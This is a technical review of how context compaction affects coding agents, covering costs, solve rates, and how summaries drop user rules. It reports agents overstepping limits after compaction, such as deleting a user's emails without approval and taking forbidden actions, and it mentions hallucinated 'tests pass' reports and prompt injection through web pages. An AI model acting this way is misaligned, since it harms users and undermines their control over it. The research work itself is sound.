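Compaction can make an agent fail by removing information it needs, but it can also help by keeping a long run within the context window and removing distracting text. Researchers measure the net effect by giving the same agent the same tasks and changing only how the harness compacts. In most of these experiments, compaction barely changed how many coding tasks the agent solved, although a few models solved far fewer. The choice of tasks may hide some of the harm.

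### Masking and summarization on short tasks

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared three ways of handling context by running SWE-agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The first let the context grow. The second masked every tool output except the latest ten. The third waited until 31 steps (each a model output and the result of its tool call) had built up, then had a model summarize the oldest 21 and kept the latest ten unchanged. All three kept the system prompt and the text of the issue. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

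| Model | Solved: no compaction | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost: no compaction | Cost: masking | Cost: summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
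| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Both methods cut costs by 41 to 57 percent in four of the five set-ups. The exception was Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which typically finished in 15 steps, too soon for a first summary.

Eight of the ten differences in success rate between the compacted and uncompacted agents could be due to chance. For Qwen3-Coder, the best model in the test, the 95 percent confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points with either method. The two exceptions both come from Gemini with reasoning, which lost 4 points with masking (p = 0.04) and 9 with summaries (p < 0.001). Among ten comparisons, a single p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence, but the nine-point loss is hard to dismiss. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers success, which leaves out this case. The only other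 set-up with reasoning seldom ran long enough to need a summary, so no reasoning model in the study summarized often and did as well as it had without compaction.

Summaries also lengthened some runs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 without compaction and 44 with masking. The researchers suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. With Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened runs instead, by 13 percent.

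The best masking setting for one harness did badly in another. In a test on only 50 issues, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that success fell sharply when OpenHands kept only the latest ten outputs, and that masking matched summarization only when it kept 58. OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a tool call in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten outputs cover less useful work in OpenHands.

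The finding about success has held up better than the finding about cost. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same masking rule on 201 issues with two newer Qwen models in mini-SWE-agent. Masking changed the share of issues solved by −0.5 percentage points for one model and +2.0 for the other. But with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, it made runs 116 and 87 percent more expensive, because it invalidates part of the cache at every step. Without a cache discount, it saved 19 and 25 percent. The discount may explain part of the disagreement, since Lindenbauer and colleagues priced Qwen3-32B without one. It doesn't explain why masking also saved money on Gemini, where cached input was cheaper.

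With one of the Qwen models, masking also added about two rereads of masked content and five steps per run. An agent that can recover what it lost still solves the issue, but takes longer.

Yang and colleagues also found that compaction's effect on success depends on the model. Summaries lowered the solve rate of Qwen3.8-27B, the model on which they saved the most money, by 7.8 percentage points. For GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, masking outputs in large batches raised the solve rate by 7.8 points because fewer runs hit the context limit. All the models tested were open and had reasoning turned off where possible, so the results may not apply to the most capable commercial models.

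### Thresholds and methods on longer tasks

Most SWE-bench issues are too short to need repeated compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used tasks on which agents work for hours. They kept the harness, OpenCode, the same throughout and chose tasks from three benchmarks:

- **PaperBench** asks an agent to write the code needed to replicate a machine-learning paper. A language model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements, in this case without running it. The study used three papers.
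- **ProgramBench** asks an agent to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The score is the share of tests that the new version passes. The study used two command-line file managers.
- **PostTrainBench** gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to do better on a given test. The study used two models and three tests.

In the first experiment, the harness had the model summarize its own work at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, they averaged between 0.7 and 2 compactions per run. Scores for Opus and GPT-5.4 hardly changed across these thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, where it matched the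 other two. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to show a clear effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted at most once per run on average, too rarely to show much about the effect of compaction.

The flat scores do not prove that compaction is harmless. A higher threshold means fewer compactions but longer contexts, so context rot could offset any benefit from losing less information. The experiment also did not test very long contexts. For the two models with million-token windows, 380,000 tokens is only 38 percent of the window, while many harnesses wait until it is 90 to 95 percent full. Within the tested range, though, a developer who uses one of these two models on similar work could reasonably choose the threshold by cost.

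The second experiment compared five methods at 160,000 tokens. The table lists the PaperBench scores that clearly differed from those of ordinary summaries, plus baseline scores that help interpret them.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarizes its own work | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Summaries plus masking of old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
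| Summaries plus a file containing the full history | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Removal of old reasoning before the summary | No loss | 0.43 | No loss |
| Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method beat ordinary summaries by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. On ProgramBench, the choice of method made no significant difference for any model. On PaperBench, Haiku worked as a cheaper summarizer for Opus but not for the two OpenAI models, possibly because Haiku and Opus both come from Anthropic. The study did not test this explanation. Developers of a harness that supports several models would have to test a cheaper summarizer with each model before switching to it.

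A file with the full history did not help, which is surprising because it makes every lost detail recoverable. Perhaps the agents rarely needed those details or did not look for them in the file. The study tested only methods that work without further training. The gains that Zhang and colleagues reported for AutoCompact came from training the model to compact, so they do not contradict this result.

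### How much the results can support

With two runs per task, each average covers six runs for PaperBench, four for ProgramBench and twelve for PostTrainBench. Averages over so few runs can hide a moderate loss or show a large difference by chance. The study also makes 36 comparisons with the baseline (four alternative methods on three models and three benchmarks), so about two would pass a 5 percent significance test even if no method had any effect. The drops for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex are large enough to take seriously, but their exact size is uncertain.

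The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid result, such as those where the program did not compile. If a bad summary caused an agent to submit nothing usable, the loss would appear in the failure rates, not the scores. Failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, but no method consistently failed more often than the others. PaperBench had no such failures.

GPT-5.4 kept its scores even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. This counts against the simplest of several explanations that Salle and colleagues offer for GPT-5.3-Codex's weakness, which is that it compacted more often. The number of compactions is also poor evidence of cause, because an agent in trouble compacts more. Some of the longest GPT-5.3-Codex runs consisted mostly of rerunning the same tests and rereading the same files, which fills the context. The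 comparison between thresholds avoids this problem because the researchers set the thresholds.

Newer models may write better summaries or resume work more easily after a compaction, or developers may have trained models with million-token windows more on continuing from a summary. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right. If it is the first, the problem should shrink as models improve. Newer models have already replaced all four in the study.

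A mismatch between the model and the harness could also contribute. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the context and with summaries when a conversation grows too long. Training with that reasoning might explain why GPT-5.4 did worse when the harness removed it, but GPT-5.3-Codex lost nothing when its reasoning was removed. OpenCode also writes summaries with its own prompt, which may differ from what the model learned to use. However, GPT-5.4 performed well with OpenCode's ordinary summaries, which is some evidence against a mismatch there.

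### Why the benchmarks favor compaction

Salle and colleagues argue that their benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal is fixed from the start, no user adds instructions during the task, and the agent saves most of its progress to disk. After a compaction on ProgramBench, for example, the agent can still read the code it has written, run the tests and try the original program again.

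*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly. It took 96 SWE-bench issues that Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts and stopped one successful run of each after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps. Opus then had to finish in no more steps than the original run had left. The table shows how often it succeeded when it started over, when it had the files from the stopped run but no history, and when it had both the files and a summary. The last column is an average over twelve models that wrote the summaries.

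| Point of interruption | Original files, no history | Half-finished files, no history | Half-finished files and summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the 75 percent mark, the files alone raised the success rate by 56 points, and the summary added another 14. Early in the task, the summary added nothing. Files therefore preserve much of an agent's progress, but a summary can add information that the code does not show, such as which fixes the agent has ruled out.

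The same researchers also ran the experiment on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches and where the evidence an agent has gathered exists mainly in its context. The success rate of agents working from a summary fell from 52.9 percent at the first interruption point to 34.6 percent at the last, while in coding it rose. Averaged over the three points, agents completed 74 percent of the coding tasks and 43 percent of the searches. This is good evidence that compaction does less damage when progress is saved on disk.

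The absolute figures overstate the damage that compaction would do in a normal harness. Each summary had to be about a tenth as long as the history, and the coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far below any usual compaction threshold. At the first interruption point, the summary could be only about 230 tokens long. The step limit was also strict, so even an agent that remembered everything might fail because it took slightly more steps than the original run.

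### What would test compaction harder

A harder test would put necessary information only in the conversation. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game environments, comes close because the agent has to work out how each environment behaves and remember it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9 percent, at lower cost, with one that preserved its reasoning and compacted long conversations. The harnesses differ in more than one way, so the gap does not measure the effect of compaction alone, and the tasks are not software work. Still, the result shows that context handling can matter far more than the coding results suggest.

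Tasks that depend on many scattered details would also be difficult. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent that used compaction and scored 70.5 on a set of search questions, but 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input. A coding equivalent might be comparing hundreds of test failures from earlier in a session after compaction has removed the logs.

For everyday coding, Salle and colleagues recommend testing with long sessions in which the user adds and changes instructions. Such a test could begin with the login bug, and an hour in, the developer could forbid changes to the database schema. Later, the developer reports that keeping the old credential valid for another minute caused a security problem in production, and asks for a different fix. Neither message is in the project's files. After several compactions, the agent receives a task that would be easiest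 to complete by changing the schema or bringing back the rejected fix.

The score would have to cover compliance with the developer's rules as well as the final tests. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often dropped rules even when scores stayed level. Running the same session without compaction would help distinguish rules that the summary dropped from rules that were in the model's context but weren't followed.

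## What context integrity means

An agent can complete its task while breaking the developer's rules, so judging its context requires a standard other than its success rate. "Context integrity" is one name for such a standard, but the term has no settled definition.

NHIMG, an industry group concerned with machine accounts, defines the term in its glossary entry *Context Integrity* as assurance that an agent is working within the correct task, policy limits and purpose, and notes that vendors define it differently. Gregory, promoting a product in *The Hidden Failure Point in Financial AI*, uses the term to mean that evidence reaches the model complete, intact and from authoritative sources. Security researchers have defined related properties. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, examines whether a tool call has valid authority for the action it is about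 to take. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that the field lacks an adequate definition of a secure agent, and propose four properties concerning tools, instructions, data flow and judgment.

Both security papers are about attackers, but a coding agent's context also goes wrong without an attack. *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of data integrity, protection against tampering, from a broader sense in which data must stay correct from its collection through every later use and change. The broader sense is more useful here because it also counts accidental errors as failures, and most compaction errors are accidental.

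### Four properties

Context integrity is the degree to which a coding agent's context includes every requirement that still applies, represents its sources accurately, attributes information correctly and is up to date.

**Completeness** means that the context contains every instruction, exception, permission and settled decision that still binds the agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring all the information that the current decision needs. By that standard, the login fix would have started with an incomplete context, because the first request contained no source code. But the model could read the code when it needed it, whereas nothing prompts a model to look up a prohibition it has lost. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) specifies that a standing constraint binds until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends.

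**Fidelity** means the text has the same meaning as its source. It can be shorter or worded differently, but it must not turn a guess into a fact or a request into a demand.

**Provenance** means that the context correctly records where a passage came from and what authority that source has. The same sentence is an instruction if the developer typed it and only information if it appeared in a log.

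**Currency** means that whatever the context presents as the current state is still accurate. Records of past events can stay if they are recognizable as past.

Each example in the table breaks one property and leaves the other three intact.

| Property broken | What happened | What the context contains |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The developer forbade changes to the database schema | An accurate, current summary of the login fix, without the prohibition |
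| Fidelity | The first attempt at a fix failed because the server still returned a 401 | A summary of that test run that gives a timeout as the reason |
| Provenance | A colleague's comment in a source file reads "sessions should last 30 days" | The same sentence in a list of the developer's requirements |
| Currency | The test server was running at ten o'clock and has since crashed | The exact output from ten o'clock, with no later sign of the crash |

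In the fidelity example, the failed run is in the past, so the context is not wrong about the present state, but the agent may still waste an hour on time limits. In the provenance example, the comment is still in the file, word for word, but the agent may change the session length even though nobody asked it to.

### How transfers damage the context

Shah and Kathrotia trace such damage to when the harness moves information between the context, the session history, the environment and persistent memory. They describe three ways a transfer can fail and eight kinds of transfer, including reading tool output, compacting, writing to memory and rolling back.

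A transfer can bring unchecked content into the context. A web page might contain an instruction that the model follows as if the developer had given it, which is a failure of provenance. The harness might also load a note from memory without checking whether it still applies, which is a failure of currency.

A transfer can also lose or distort information by rewriting content. A summary may omit a constraint, which breaks completeness, or misreport a test result, which breaks fidelity. When the harness merges notes in memory, it may keep a claim but drop the limits on the source's authority, which breaks provenance. Deletion, such as dropping the oldest turns, also belongs in this group, although it rewrites nothing.

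Finally, a transfer can restore an earlier state incompletely. If a developer rewinds the code but not the conversation, the context still describes an edit that no longer exists. Shah and Kathrotia describe a subtler case from tests of seven families of open-weight models. After the harness abandoned a line of work, the server's cache still held the keys and values computed for the discarded text. They changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request did not contain that text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The context was intact, since it consists of the tokens in the request, but the model did not work from those tokens alone. The fault requires a server that keeps a session's state after an abort, so Shah and Kathrotia do not expect it in ordinary prompt caches, which match exact text.

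The three failures therefore do not correspond one to one with the four properties. They also do not cover a common cause of outdated context, in which a developer edits a file by hand and the harness does not transfer the change into the context.

### Problems that resemble a loss of integrity

Context rot concerns how well a model uses its context, while integrity concerns the text itself. An auditor could check integrity by comparing the context with its sources, without running the model. Improving one can also worsen the other. *GenericAgent* points out that adding potentially relevant material makes a context more complete but less concise, and that this tension would remain even if the window were unlimited. Judgment integrity, one of the properties that Qu and colleagues propose, also concerns how a model uses its context. For example, it requires an agent reviewing a paper to reach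 the same verdict whether or not the paper praises itself. The agent could fail that test even with an exact, correctly labeled copy of the paper in its context.

Hallucination is a fault in the model's output, such as a report that the tests passed when nobody ran them. In an agent, that output soon becomes part of the model's input. If the harness resends the false report as the model's own earlier message, its provenance is correct, but its content is unfaithful to the record of the run, which shows that no tests were executed. If a summary then lists "all tests pass" as an established fact, it removes the only sign in the context that the claim came from the model.

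Task success is also a separate matter. Santos-Grueiro notes that a patch can be wrong even when the agent had full authority to make it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark that shows the reverse, in which agents often produced a correct result but also took an unauthorized action. Salle and colleagues rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent compacted, but the rescored results fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. An ordinary score can therefore miss the violations entirely. The results do not show that compaction caused the violations, because long runs involve more compaction and also offer more chances to break a rule.

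Context integrity is most easily confused with "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy means information flows in ways that suit the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an agent may share to arrange a delivery but not to request product support. A coding agent that copies a customer's address from a log into a public bug report violates contextual integrity, even if the copy is exact, current and correctly attributed. An agent that forgets the rule about the schema damages context integrity without disclosing any private information.

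Some authors connect the two ideas. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) counts contextual integrity as one of four areas of data integrity, along with input, processing and storage. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) applies Nissenbaum's theory to attacks that make a harmful action look appropriate to the model. A false claim about who is making a request, or on what terms, would violate both kinds of integrity.

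### Hard cases

Suppose the developer writes, "Update the outdated dependencies, but leave the login library at version 4." Later, the summary reads, "The developer asked for the outdated dependencies to be updated. Eleven of the twelve are done." Both sentences are true, but the agent will probably update the login library next. The context fails on completeness because it omits an exception that still applies. Checking whether each sentence in the summary is true would not reveal the omission. The check has to start from the original conversation and look in the summary for each requirement that still applies.

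If the context preserves a rule word for word and the model doesn't follow it, that is a failure of compliance, and the context's integrity is intact. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found 137 constraints that the summary had kept and that became relevant again. The agent violated 26 of them (19 percent), compared with 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. Failures of compliance and failures of integrity need different remedies. Restoring a rule can help only if the rule was lost. If the model breaks a rule that is still in its context, the harness has to block the action.

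An experiment by Wang and colleagues is a less clear example. An agent was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the user's next message repeated the rule, it still did so in 13. The context in those 13 sessions contained the rule but also the same summary as before. In the session they illustrate, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional email and spam. Repeating a rule restores completeness but doesn't correct an unfaithful account of the task, so these 13 sessions are not all pure failures of compliance.

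If someone changes a file after the harness copies it into the context, the copy is still faithful and correctly attributed, but it is no longer current. The context then lacks integrity even though the harness copied the file perfectly, because integrity describes the condition of the context, not who is at fault. Schneier on Security likewise counts a system that cannot guarantee accurate data as an integrity breach, even if nobody manipulated the data. The harness can make the context as a whole accurate again without removing the old copy by appending a note that the file has changed, as Claude Code does. The note identifies the copy as an earlier version.

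In the last case, the developer says, "Let's skip the slow tests for now," and the model saves a note for future sessions that reads, "Never run the slow tests." The note drops the words "for now", so fidelity fails. If the model had instead saved the exact words under the heading "Permanent rules", the wording and the speaker would be right, but the heading would give the remark more authority than it had, so provenance would fail. Either way, the agent would follow a rule the developer never set. The case is harder when the developer doesn't say "for now". Developers often leave the scope of an instruction unstated, and a faithful note can't be more definite than they were. It would quote the remark with its date and the task at hand, so that the agent could check in a later session whether it still applies.

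### Whether a lossy summary can have integrity

There is a simple argument that it can't. *KVMem* (2026) considers two histories that lead to the same summary. In one, the developer forbade changes to the schema, and in the other, the developer allowed them. If both become "login fix in progress, tests still to run", the model receives identical text in both cases, so it has no basis for acting differently and can get both right only by luck. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent's belief after compaction as a mixture of the beliefs that all the compatible histories would justify. If a quarter of those histories contain the ban, even a perfect reader of the summary can conclude only that there is a 25 percent chance that the developer forbade schema changes.

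If a summary has a fixed size and the history keeps growing, some different histories must end up with the same summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to remember a series of coin tosses. Eventually, two different series share a summary, and the agent will sometimes be wrong when asked about a toss on which they differ.

The argument assumes that any toss might matter later. If the only later question is whether the number of heads was even, one bit is enough for a series of any length. So integrity depends on what later actions need. A summary is complete for a given set of actions if every history that could have produced it permits, requires and forbids the same actions in that set. Its contents must also be faithful, correctly attributed and current, but brevity does not rule out any of these.

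The harness can keep every rule because there are few of them, so it does not have to predict later actions to decide which rules to keep. Salle and colleagues identified 269 user constraints in 44 coding sessions, or about six per session. At an assumed 50 tokens each, one session's constraints would take up about 300 tokens. The harness still has to recognize them as constraints.

Findings are too numerous to keep in full, so a summary of them can have integrity only with respect to the work that seems likely, and the agent needs another way to get the rest. *You don't need long context* notes that the coin-toss problem disappears if the harness stores every message and gives the agent a tool for reading the record selectively.

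Researchers can also test a summary by its effect on behavior. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) samples 24 possible next actions from the same agent with recent events summarized and with them kept word for word, without carrying out any of the actions. In the OpenClaw harness, summaries preserved part of the influence of recent events but consistently weakened it. For example, when the right response was to stop, the agent with the summary more often kept working. This test comes close to directly measuring integrity relative to later actions, but it covers only the next action, and a rule about the schema may not matter for hours. The full history is also an imperfect benchmark, because if the model ignores the rule even with the whole conversation in its context, a summary that omits the rule will appear to have changed nothing.

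## Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her AI agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Wang and colleagues recount that it reportedly began deleting emails after her large inbox triggered a compaction. They recreated the situation because one user's account cannot establish the cause.

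Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 messages totaling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to." The deletion tool did not require separate approval. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it with the prompt OpenClaw uses, and a scripted message told the agent to continue. The researchers made 20 summaries and resumed from each five times, with differently worded messages. In these 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 13 when the first message after compaction restated the rule.

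The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent). In the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37 percent). This suggests that the missing rule was the main cause, although the percentages are uncertain because they depend on only 20 summaries.

### How many constraints survive

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called ConPact. They wrote 15 constraints, such as using metric units, never sending an email on the user's behalf, and searching the web before every answer. They added one constraint to the first user message of a long history, had a compactor shorten the history, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the result still stated the constraint. A person labeled 50 of the results without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts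 in all 50 cases.

The histories came from a tool-using agent, a research agent and ordinary chats. Most were about 100,000 tokens long, but those for GPT-5.4-mini were 220,000. The last column of the table covers a separate test with 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, paired with the coding runs that resolved those issues. The figures are the percentage of constraints that survived.

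| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat | GitHub issues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
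| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 | – |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent for planted constraints, but the 24 individual results range from 0 to 98 percent. Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, while the Anthropic prompt has only a general request for whatever would help the model continue. Pi's section helped in the agent histories but not in the chats, which the researchers made by joining about 128 separate conversations into one.

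Most compactors kept a larger share of the real constraints than of the planted ones, but none kept more than 28.6 percent of the real ones. Even keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent of them, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint in those turns as they worked.

Users can affect whether a constraint survives by how and where they state it. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, 24 percent of constraints in the tool-use histories survived when the user stated them without emphasis, and 38 percent when the user began with "This is an important constraint." Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions. Position made a larger difference. With the same model and prompt, 36 percent survived from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle of the history and 80 percent from the last message. These compactors are therefore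 most likely to lose a rule that a developer states at the start of a long session, such as a ban on schema changes.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what agents do once a rule is gone from their context. In each test, an agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. For example, one rule allowed email only to company addresses, and the request was to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program, rather than a language model, checked the agent's final tool call for violations.

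Seven models attempted nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After one compaction, models broke it in 30 percent of runs, with rates ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs.

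Violations of company policies, such as a spending limit or a required region for deployments, rose from 0 to 50 percent. Violations of common safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose only to 6 percent, because models tend to refuse such requests even without a rule. "Do not change the database schema" is more like a company policy, because changing a schema is ordinary work and only the developer's instruction keeps the model from doing it.

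Three further results connect the violations to the summary. First, across the compacted runs of five models, including runs with deliberate interference, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38 percent of the 315 where the summary omitted it. Second, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Third, Chen had one model write the summary and another continue from it. The table shows the percentage of these runs with a violation.

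| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM did well in the main test largely because of its own summaries. When it continued from another model's summary, it broke the rule in about half the runs. The choice of continuing model also matters. With summaries by DeepSeek, the violation rate ranged from 33 to 93 percent depending on which model continued (first row). Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent does not is therefore too strong.

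The tests also used unusually short summaries. In a separate experiment, 88 percent of rules survived when summaries were limited to 300 words, and models broke them in 7 percent of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23 percent survived and violations rose to 28 percent. The 30 percent in the main result was measured under severe compaction, with the forbidden action requested immediately afterward, so it does not estimate how often agents break rules in normal use. The problem also occurred with a summarizer other than Chen's own. With the summarization component of LangMem, a library for agent memory, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 percent.

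### Rules and requests in long coding sessions

Salle and colleagues checked for lost rules in the long coding runs, where compaction had mostly left scores unchanged. ProgramBench requires the agent to write an original implementation, not copy the reference program into its submission, and not use the internet. These three rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. OpenCode's summarization prompt asks for constraints that should persist.

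On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules. The models differed widely across all compactions, as the table shows.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

A language model made these judgments. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries, most disagreements were over rules that the model had counted as present and the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

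The second part of the study used SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In a sample of 44 Claude Code sessions, the next summary preserved 81 percent of the 269 constraints users had given. The figure was 75.5 percent with a second judge from another model family.

Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, such as a warning that the program should show. But they dropped 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of exclusions, which are rules about what the agent must leave alone, such as the one about the schema.

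Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't build a feature if the summary omits what the feature is, but it can continue if the summary omits that a file is off limits. The agent can also recover many feature requirements from the code it has already written. It can't recover a rule against changing a file this way, because obeying the rule produces no code.

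### Why 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

The two averages come from different models, prompts, constraints and judges, and the difference in models probably matters a lot. On ProgramBench, which used the same harness, prompt and rules for every model, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83 percent of the rules and those by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9 percent. Most of ConPact's compactors were either small open-weight models or methods that used no language model to write a summary, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code.

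The prompt can matter as much. In ConPact's research histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26 percent of constraints with one prompt and 98 percent with the other.

Planted constraints are also harder to keep. A request for metric units may be unrelated to the rest of the history, so a summarizer is less likely to mention it. Many SWE-chat constraints were part of the work itself, and 36 percent were feature requirements. But this explains only some of the gap. Excluding feature requirements, the SWE-chat summaries still kept about 74 percent of constraints, while retention in ConPact's own test with real constraints never exceeded 28.6 percent.

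Finally, the judges applied different standards. ConPact counted a constraint as preserved only if the summary stated it as an instruction. The judge for SWE-chat also accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, so an accurate description of a half-built feature could preserve the requirement behind it.

Neither number is a general retention rate for coding agents. The 81 percent is closer to what a developer using Claude Code might experience, but it combines a small loss of feature requirements with much larger losses of the rules that restrict the agent.

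### Loss over repeated compactions

A rule that survives one compaction can disappear in the next. If each summary is based on the previous one, and a rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each time, its chance of surviving ten compactions is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the chance is 81 percent each time, the chance of surviving all ten is 12 percent. Once the rule is gone, later summaries cannot restore it unless the user or another source states it again. Chen found that violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

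On ProgramBench, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Part of this rise may come from the later averages including fewer models, rather than from compounding. Suppose one model omits 0.5 rules from every summary and compacts 5 times per run, while another omits 2.7 and compacts 28 times. With equal numbers of runs, the average is 1.6 for the first five summaries and 2.7 from the sixth onward, although neither model has become worse.

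In Salle and colleagues' data, the two GPT models compacted several times as often as Opus at the lowest threshold tested, so the models that lose the most rules also supply most of the late summaries. When the researchers plotted each model separately, the two GPT models were already missing more than one rule on average after the first compaction. The combined curve therefore probably exaggerates how quickly a single agent loses its rules, but it can't show by how much.

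The first compaction also lost a larger share of the rules than later ones did on average. The first summaries kept 69 percent of the rules, and 36 percent were left after the tenth compaction, which implies a survival rate of about 93 percent for each compaction after the first. If every compaction had kept only 69 percent of the remaining rules, about 2 percent would have been left. One likely reason for the difference is that a rule listed in a summary is easier to carry over than one buried in a long conversation. If so, the first compaction is the most important one to check.

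### Weaker attention in long contexts

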